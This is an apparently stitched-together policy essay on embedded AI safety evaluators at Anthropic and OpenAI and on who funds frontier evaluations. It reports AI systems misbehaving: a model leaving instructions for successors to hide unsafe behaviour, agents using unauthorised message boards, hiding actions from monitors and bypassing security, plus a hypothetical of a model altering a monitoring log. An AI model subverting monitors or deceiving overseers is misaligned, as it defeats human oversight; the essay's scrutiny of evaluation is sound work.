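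Accenture uses Claude, earns money by helping others use it, and now has to judge whether it is safe. A severe public finding could embarrass the consultants who had just recommended Claude. Accenture also has a reason to look for flaws, because clients may blame it if Claude fails in a system it installed. But it could protect those clients by having Anthropic fix the flaws quietly, so it has more reason to test thoroughly than to publish its findings frankly.

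More than 100 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on the day of the announcement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter calls for embedded evaluators that are not owned or controlled by a frontier AI company, whose pay does not depend on their findings, and that have no "other significant commercial business" with such companies.

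Accenture appears to meet the ownership condition. It is a large consulting firm with its own shareholders, and nothing in the announcement indicates that Anthropic has a stake in it or a say in how it is run.

Accenture clearly fails the condition on other business. Its relationship with Anthropic includes a joint business group, 30,000 trained staff and the largest deployment of one of Anthropic's main products. It is hard to argue that this business is not "significant", even if Anthropic's custom is small for a firm of Accenture's size. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also contrasts the business group with the letter and concludes that the relationship deserves attention.

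The condition on pay is harder to judge. A direct fee breaches it only if the fee depends on the findings, and neither company has said that Accenture's does. But the letter also covers any "other reward". If Accenture came to believe that it would lose its place as Anthropic's favoured partner after a harsh report, part of its income would depend on its findings even with a fixed fee. Outsiders would need to see the contract, and probably a few years of reports, to know whether this happens.

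Anthropic's definition of independence is looser than the letter's on this point. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has so many other clients that it could plausibly pass Anthropic's test of financial dependence and still fail the letter's. The letter's wording seems better, because a firm can want to please a valuable client without depending on that client for its survival.

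The same conflict could arise elsewhere. *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (Constellation Research, 2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic. If Accenture evaluates several developers, it will depend less on each one, but a weakness in its methods could affect them all, as happened with Irregular. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

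### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but in the long term it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces this position to a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding and access.

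Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements. In September it was discussing pilots with METR, which refuses fees from developers, and with other organisations that would use their own money. This is a sensible precaution. If a paid evaluator and a donor-funded one disagree about the same evidence, readers have a reason to look more closely at both, provided both are free to publish.

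Urgency is a fair reason to pay an evaluator now instead of waiting for a pooled fund, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator had to be a business partner. The best argument for Accenture is probably its size, since nonprofit evaluators are small. Anthropic emphasised Accenture's knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI. That knowledge should help it test safeguards in ordinary use, but is less obviously useful for deciding whether a training process is producing a deceptive model.

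Accenture could reduce the conflict by separating Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude. The evaluators would need their own managers, and their pay and promotion should not depend on the partnership's revenue. The two companies could also publish their contract's terms on redaction, renewal and termination. These measures would not meet the letter's requirements, but they would give readers some evidence to check.

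### METR's better terms

Anthropic announced METR's employee-level access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

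Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it may ask for redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This is a useful protection because a developer that stretched the categories to hide an embarrassing finding would risk a public complaint.

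| | Accenture, as announced in September | METR, as announced in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR's donors |
| Access | "Comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's risk staff |
| Publication | Left open | No prior approval, limited redactions |
| Other ties to Anthropic | Joint business group, large user of Claude Code | Free tokens, former employees, social ties |

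The October terms give METR more independence in what it writes than it had in its recent assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. METR did that work unpaid and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR also stated that the summary did not assess the model's alignment. The October terms give it a better chance of studying alignment, because its staff can see how Anthropic trains its models.

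Anthropic now sorts outside evaluators into three levels. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and may publish without approval. According to UA.News, METR was the only evaluator at the highest level in mid-October. Accenture, which Anthropic had presented a month earlier as its first embedded evaluator, therefore did not yet have the fullest access. METR may simply have been ready sooner, since it had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year.

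Six people are very few for the job, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that the team has an employee's volume of material to get through, including risk reviews, training records and incident reports, and also has to design its own tests. He expects real findings in the areas it has time to examine and little assurance about the rest. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, and METR could hardly spare many more people from its small staff. Accenture's money would be most useful in easing this shortage, if Anthropic gave Accenture's evaluators the same freedom to publish.

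Anthropic may add more evaluators. In October, it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. By 30 November, it had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes making them one of five principles of a law on frontier AI. Such a law could stop a developer from ending evaluators' access at will. But a developer could still give the job to a partner unless the law also barred evaluators with other significant business at the company.

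## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will each study how OpenAI aligns or monitors its models. Goodfire will use interpretability to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training. These groups will see much that OpenAI normally keeps from outsiders, but their access falls short of what Sam Altman promised two months earlier.

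On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay on pacing AI, Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in opening up to outside evaluators, and that they would have "employee-like access" to its internal systems (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors' findings were published. That is normal practice for a security hole, which attackers could use as soon as they read about it. It is harder to justify for a finding about a model's honesty, which may have no quick fix.

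### Three assessments and their terms

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave and builds tools for analysing AI agents. It published the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research described its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR's terms are known mainly from OpenAI's announcement, much of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

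| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? |
| Length | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December |
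| Team | Six people | Not reported | Number not reported; OpenAI approves each member |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, code, reasoning and rewards from training, monitoring systems, chosen staff | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chain of thought; selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
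| Payment | Not reported; Apollo normally charges a market price | None, under METR's usual policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Publication | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted | Findings, with confidential information redacted | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. Training is a useful place to look because the message boards that OpenAI's agents used without permission first appeared during training. But METR can't tell from a single run whether a fault is specific to that run or common to OpenAI's methods.

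OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive than what METR outlines in their alignment assessment proposal". METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Transluce will assess OpenAI's tests more than its models. If OpenAI reports that a model deceived people in 1% of test scenarios, the usefulness of that figure depends on what the scenarios cover. A set of only coding tasks, for example, would miss a model that lies to customers. Transluce can run some of its own tests for comparison and read OpenAI's safety case documents, which set out the company's argument that a model is safe enough to use.

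Transluce can ask for more access during its work. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so under these terms Transluce could describe its faults to the committee but not to Hugging Face or anyone else outside. The committee may well act on such a report, but the public could not tell whether it had.

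### What Apollo will test

Apollo will look for subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. OpenAI has already seen similar behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

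The assessment covers four claims that Apollo Research had proposed six weeks before the agreement, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo argued there that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to keep building frontier models safely.

1. Training did not encourage subversion. Apollo will have transcripts from training along with the rewards the model earned, so it can check whether subversive behaviour was paying off.
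2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion. Apollo can examine OpenAI's results and run tests of its own.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will have access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged.
4. Anyone monitoring the model would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo has to judge whether the chain of thought would give the model away.

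The claim about internal use is the hardest to establish, because one missed attempt would make it false. It also depends on the claim about reasoning. If a model can plan without writing anything incriminating, a clean record of internal use may only mean that the monitors missed what it did.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims. Each will explain Apollo's methods and conclusions and list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may withhold material because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable.

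Conversations with staff come under tighter rules. UA.News reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone else at OpenAI approaches the team, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can't publish information from a staff conversation unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

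Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms did not include this right, so readers might never learn that a report was incomplete.

### How one finding would reach the public

Suppose Apollo searches 20,000 transcripts from the training of an unreleased model. In 60 of them, or 0.3%, the model altered a log that OpenAI's monitoring software reads. The model earned an average reward of 0.8 in those 60, compared with 0.6 in the rest, which suggests that training was encouraging the behaviour. An engineer on the approved list then tells Apollo that her team had noticed the problem three weeks earlier and let the run continue to avoid a delay.

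Apollo could publish its main conclusion, that training appeared to reward subversion, and OpenAI could not object just because this was embarrassing. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the transcripts, the reward figures and any description of the log, since these might reveal how it trains and monitors its models. Readers would then know that Apollo had found a problem and that redactions had weakened the evidence they could see, but they might not know whether the model had altered the log in 60 transcripts or 6,000.

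The engineer's account concerns the company's conduct, so OpenAI has more reason to keep it quiet. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can publish it. Apollo could also look for written proof, such as a dated entry in OpenAI's records of changes to the training run. Without either, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation and that this left a gap in Apollo's conclusions, perhaps about when staff learned of the problem. An attentive reader would be suspicious but couldn't be sure. OpenAI might have refused because the engineer had her dates wrong.

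If the engineer is not on the list, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before she can tell Apollo anything of substance, so she may decide to say nothing. Apollo then doesn't know to look for a dated entry, and its report can't mention the gap. The transparency rules work fairly well for evidence that OpenAI removes after Apollo has found it, but they don't help if the engineer never talks to Apollo.

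The attestation rule is meant to prevent errors. Employees speculate and misremember, and a company can reasonably object to an assessor publishing a casual remark as fact. But Apollo could instead check the remark with a second employee or publish it alongside OpenAI's denial. Either method would let readers see the disputed claim, which the current rule allows OpenAI to withhold.

### Do the terms match Altman's pledge?

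The assessors don't have the same access as OpenAI employees. Transluce says in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The differences are largest in whom the assessors can talk to, which models they can study and what they are there to check.

An employee looking into a fault can ask whichever colleague is likely to know about it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have real permission to talk to staff. She probably means Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's description of their work mentions researchers who can provide context. She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Access to these would partly make up for the restrictions on interviews, because an assessor could see which employees had raised which concerns before anyone chose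 the interviewees.

OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. It also has a process for giving assessors official statements about things they have learned informally, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both measures are useful, but OpenAI controls them.

OpenAI also largely chooses which models are assessed. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, and Transluce gets access to a handful of models. A company could use such limits to steer assessors towards its best-behaved systems. There is no sign of that in METR's case, since a company trying to do so would be unlikely to choose its largest training run.

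thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its promises, which was Amodei's main reason for embedding evaluators. Two come close, since Apollo will examine internal use and Transluce will read OpenAI's safety case documents, but neither has the task of comparing OpenAI's conduct with its commitments.

Anthropic's October agreement with METR is much closer to what Altman promised. OpenAI linked its programme to the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets that commitment. But OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise, and he takes this as a sign that the company is backing away from it.

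### Three dismissed researchers

Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October, citing sources who said OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

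Two of the three had worked on investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. All three had also publicly expressed alarm. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

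In an open letter on 8 October, the fired safety researchers denied mishandling information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they addressed the letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee that will receive Transluce's full report. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, to preserve people's ability to monitor models, and to let its safety staff talk openly with colleagues elsewhere.

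Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he said he had never done, and he called the firing "pretextual". He and Korbak told CNBC they believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with evaluators.

OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors. According to thezvi, it also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but did not explain how.

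Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing other people or secrets. The researchers may have done no more than their jobs required, since helping an outside investigation involves passing on a lot of sensitive information. Both accounts could be partly true, if OpenAI found a real breach of its rules but would have overlooked it in someone less critical. One of Balesni's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but six weeks later OpenAI announced a new agreement with METR.

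Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside groups. His account is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company, but it is easy to believe. Whoever is right, employees who don't know which conversations led to three colleagues losing their jobs have good reason to avoid any that might be risky.

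An approved list of interviewees could help a little, because OpenAI would find it hard to punish employees for conversations it had arranged. People on the list may therefore speak more freely than they would without one. But people left off the list have even more reason to keep quiet, and an assessor can't easily find them without help.

### Bridge or substitute?

The three former employees think the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he saw auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". An assessor with a specific job will look for the problems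 that the contract's drafters anticipated, and few people would have anticipated anything like the Hugging Face break-in.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. A group that wants wide access therefore has to negotiate for it on its own, and may worry that OpenAI will prefer a less demanding group. Common minimum terms, like those the AI Evaluator Forum has proposed, would reduce the pressure to ask for less.

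OpenAI defends the agreements by saying that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said assessors would have deep access to the sensitive models and tools that matter most for judging important safety claims. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about narrow scope, because six people may learn more in four months with a well-defined question and the right training records than with access to everything and no plan.

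Developers also worry that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to a rival, as Reuters reported in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. METR has staff inside Anthropic too, so OpenAI would be taking a real risk if it let METR's staff browse its Slack. It could reduce that risk by requiring a separate team for each developer and a waiting period before anyone moved between them. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so confidentiality is a weaker reason to restrict which employees an assessor may interview.

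The best evidence for the defence is how much the terms have improved since the summer. In June, METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on the results (METR, 2026). From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site and the devices it lent them stayed in the building.

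The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators weren't allowed to disclose what it removed.

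Even so, two outsiders with limited access found serious flaws in three weeks, which is a strong argument for giving more outsiders access. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers when redactions or refusals have damaged their work, which METR and Redwood could not do in the summer. Most critics would probably have welcomed these terms if OpenAI had announced them before Altman made his pledge.

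Mowshowitz takes roughly this view. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, and hopes the pilot will lead to the access Altman promised. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, finds METR's task extremely narrow but thinks the collaborations are a reasonable first step. OpenAI is under other pressure to go further. California sued it in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

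The next agreement with Transluce will be an early test of OpenAI's intentions. The two organisations plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with more models and deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce would also learn how the test results influence decisions to release a model, which none of the first four assessments covers. The details are not final.

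## Who pays: donors, companies, governments and pooled funds

Most of the evaluations in developers' system cards are the developers' own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same few outsiders appear in several developers' cards, and some of them receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

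These figures give every evaluation equal weight, so a three-day check may count as much as a three-week investigation. They also leave out any evaluation that a developer chose not to cite, and such selection can matter a good deal. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites simulations of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, in which a company that privately tested 20 variants of a model could expect its best score to rise by about 50 points.

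### How concentrated is the money?

The study found that a small set of donors, companies and governments supplies much of the funding, and that chance alone would not produce this concentration. A test of this kind compares the real pattern with random ones. Suppose 20 funders share 100 funding links to evaluators. If the links were random, each funder would have about five, and few would have more than ten. If three funders had 60 of the links, chance could not plausibly explain it.

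Comparing grants with chance is a weak test, however, because some donors are much richer than others and few of them care about AI safety. A comparison with another small research field would better show whether AI evaluation depends unusually heavily on a few funders.

The map also shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, so an evaluator that lists every donor will look more entangled than one that publishes nothing, even if the second relies on a single developer's fees. Three pooled funds that all draw on one fortune look like three sources, so funding could be more concentrated than the study found. It could also be less concentrated, if many small donors go unrecorded.

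### What the grant programmes pay for

Building an evaluation and running it on a new model are different jobs, although Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that the line between them can blur. Grant programmes mostly pay for building tests or for more basic research. The developer, a government institute or the evaluator's general funds usually pay for running the tests on an unreleased model.

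Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, issued a call for better capability evaluations, with an April 2025 deadline. It offered $200,000 to $5 million per project, for six months to two years. For-profit companies could apply but faced a higher bar. It wanted to test AI agents on tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days, because models soon reach top scores on easier tests. It also wanted tests on which a high score would be strong evidence of danger. On many existing tests, a model that fails probably can't do the harmful task, but one that passes might not be able to do it either.

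The call was mainly about capabilities, but it also covered ways to give outsiders secure access and one question in deception research, whether fine-tuning reliably prevents sandbagging. Open Philanthropy had funded benchmarks through an earlier call, and the British and American institutes used them to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. This division of labour seems sensible, since a donor can pay for a good test but can't obtain the unreleased model.

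AI developers provide part of the money in the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several donors in October 2023, and it has totalled a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists mostly evaluation projects, such as SecureBio's tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic later hired, won a grant for automated red-teaming in biosecurity.

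Apollo Research also won a grant, to build monitors that detect scheming without access to a model's internals. Apollo says it refuses grants from companies it evaluates, but OpenAI backs the fund and is the company Apollo evaluates most often. Presumably Apollo thinks that money from a shared fund doesn't carry the same obligation. That view is defensible, but it depends on who runs the fund. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, the developers' own industry body, has managed it since.

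The AI Safety Fund limited its first round of grants to research on deployed versions of models, so that round could not have paid for a test before launch (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*). The fund's remaining money will go to narrowly defined research projects.

The Alignment Project, run by AISI, is larger and less directly concerned with evaluation. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that it began in July 2025 with £15 million and a promise of free computing credits from Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, so about one in 13 succeeded. The winners include LawZero, a nonprofit designing an AI system whose reasoning is easier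 to inspect, and a team of economists studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control. Some of the funded work bears on deception, but none of the three projects the institute describes tests a particular company's model.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, and the advisory board includes a researcher from Google DeepMind. The money goes to outside researchers, so it does not pay for AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. But it does give AISI another reason, besides its need for access, to stay on good terms with a company it evaluates.

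For interpretability, the clearest source of funding is Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offers $300,000 to $1 million for one- to three-year projects on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* covers research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier systems, with some grants above $5 million.

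Small grants can also be useful. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition that pays for a public dashboard for comparing evaluation results across models and developers. The coalition has about 400 members and built a common format for evaluation results, which the American institute has adopted.

| Programme | Whose money | Size of grants | Main purpose | Applications |
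|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's evaluation call | Donors | $200,000 to $5 million | Capability evaluation, some work on sandbagging and access | Deadline April 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and several donors | About $450,000 on average in the latest round | Evaluation, with one grant for detecting scheming | Remaining money for narrow projects |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and donors | £50,000 to £1 million | Alignment research | Closed |
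| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability | Donors | $300,000 to $1 million | Interpretability aimed at deception | Deadline May 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Donors | Up to $5 million or more | Understanding and controlling risks | Deadline May 2026 |

The last column is discouraging for anyone hoping to build an organisation on this money. The UK AI Security Institute had promised a second Alignment Project round for the summer of 2026, but by August the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. Two-year project grants are also poorly suited to evaluators, which need to pay skilled staff between launches so that they are available when a developer sends a model with a week's notice.

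### Donors have interests too

Several funders recur across these programmes. Schmidt Sciences runs its own funding calls and has supported the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and METR. The Packard Foundation has supported METR and the AI Safety Fund. Eric Schmidt has also invested in Goodfire. None of this shows that anyone has influenced a finding, but it helps explain why critics of the field don't assume that donor-funded work is independent.

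Donors have the most influence over which questions evaluators ask. In its call for proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks for abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, and it preferred tests of hacking to tests of general programming skill. A researcher who thinks unfair hiring software is more urgent would have had to look elsewhere for funding. Donors are entitled to their priorities, but the public may take a long list of studies on one danger as proof that it is the greatest.

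Personal ties are common as well. The page *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a Coefficient Giving officer who makes grants for technical research and used to work at Apollo Research. Coefficient Giving has funded Apollo, though there is no public evidence that he handles grants to Apollo. His experience probably makes him better at the job, but a rule keeping him away from Apollo's applications would have very little downside.

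Some nonprofits have their own investments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, holds AI and semiconductor stocks in a diversified portfolio and also sells research to industry. It discloses both in *Support us* and promises to name the sponsors of its research. The stocks seem to create only a minor conflict of interest, since a single benchmark score would hardly affect the value of a diversified portfolio. They would create a larger conflict for an organisation that judged whether a company could release its main product.

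Donations can also stop. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack article, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and covered it from savings. If donors had paid for several years in advance, the fall was less serious than it looks. But an evaluator with one or two large donors has to worry about keeping them happy, much as a vendor does with its clients.

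Donor money is still safer than a developer's money for most purposes. A developer loses something when an evaluator criticises its model and usually controls access to that model, while a typical donor has no model under test and can't revoke access. The exception is a donor with a large stake in one developer, which is why the argument over METR's funders focused on who owned Anthropic's shares.

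Evaluators can reduce any one donor's influence by taking money from several. FAR.AI, one of the groups behind the sandbagging game, raised more than $30 million from several funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose funders include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, puts a changing group of independent assessors between donors and applicants. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, the funders' priorities guide the assessors, but they sometimes support work outside those priorities.

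Funding free of conflicts of interest would not remove every reason to distrust an evaluation. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that developers have learned to benefit from mildly frightening test results, because results that make a model look dangerous also make it look impressive. People will trust evaluations less as a basis for policy the more they look like company publicity. This problem also affects donor-funded evaluators whose results appear only in a system card.

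### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay evaluators so that the companies don't choose their own. Donors could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool resources.

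The proposed contribution is 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each for companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion. At the upper end, one company's annual payment would be several times what the AI Safety Fund has raised since 2023. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company may have little capital spending, so a fair formula would also have to count rent.

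The fund would also set entry requirements for evaluators, such as a record of red-teaming and good security. It would rotate evaluators who work with a single company. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. It is unclear how a voluntary fund could punish the companies that finance it.

Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year, half of it from a single developer that decides each year whether to renew its contract. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that contract by 30 percentage points, it reduces the evaluator's expected revenue for the next year by $600,000. If the developer does leave, the evaluator may have to dismiss half its staff.

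The other evaluator earns its $4 million from the fund, which has assigned it to four developers. A developer that dislikes the evaluator's report can't cancel the work or reduce its own contribution to the fund. If the fund ignores the developer's complaints, the evaluator's expected loss from a harsh report is zero. If complaints do have an effect, the evaluator is vulnerable because all its income comes from one payer. A harsh report that raised the chance of losing the fund's work by just 15 percentage points would also cost it an expected $600,000. The pool therefore helps only if its managers are much harder to sway than an unhappy client would be, and an industry body is not an obvious choice to manage it.

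Taxes could replace the companies' contributions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as a public good, like the national system of measurement standards, and that the law should protect it from the companies being tested. The law would also have to protect it from politicians, given the American institute's experience in 2026.

Neither arrangement gives an evaluator a reason to work hard. If the fee is fixed and nobody checks the results, an evaluator can rerun last year's tests and keep the money it saves. Simulations so far offer little guidance on how evaluators' incentives affect the market. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a model of evaluator capture, market concentration rose slightly when simple rules controlled the participants and fell in two runs when language models controlled them. Much better evidence comes from a different industry.

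### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative with the state regulator, randomly placing about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

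The old system produced false audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. When independent technicians measured the same pollutant, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

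The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

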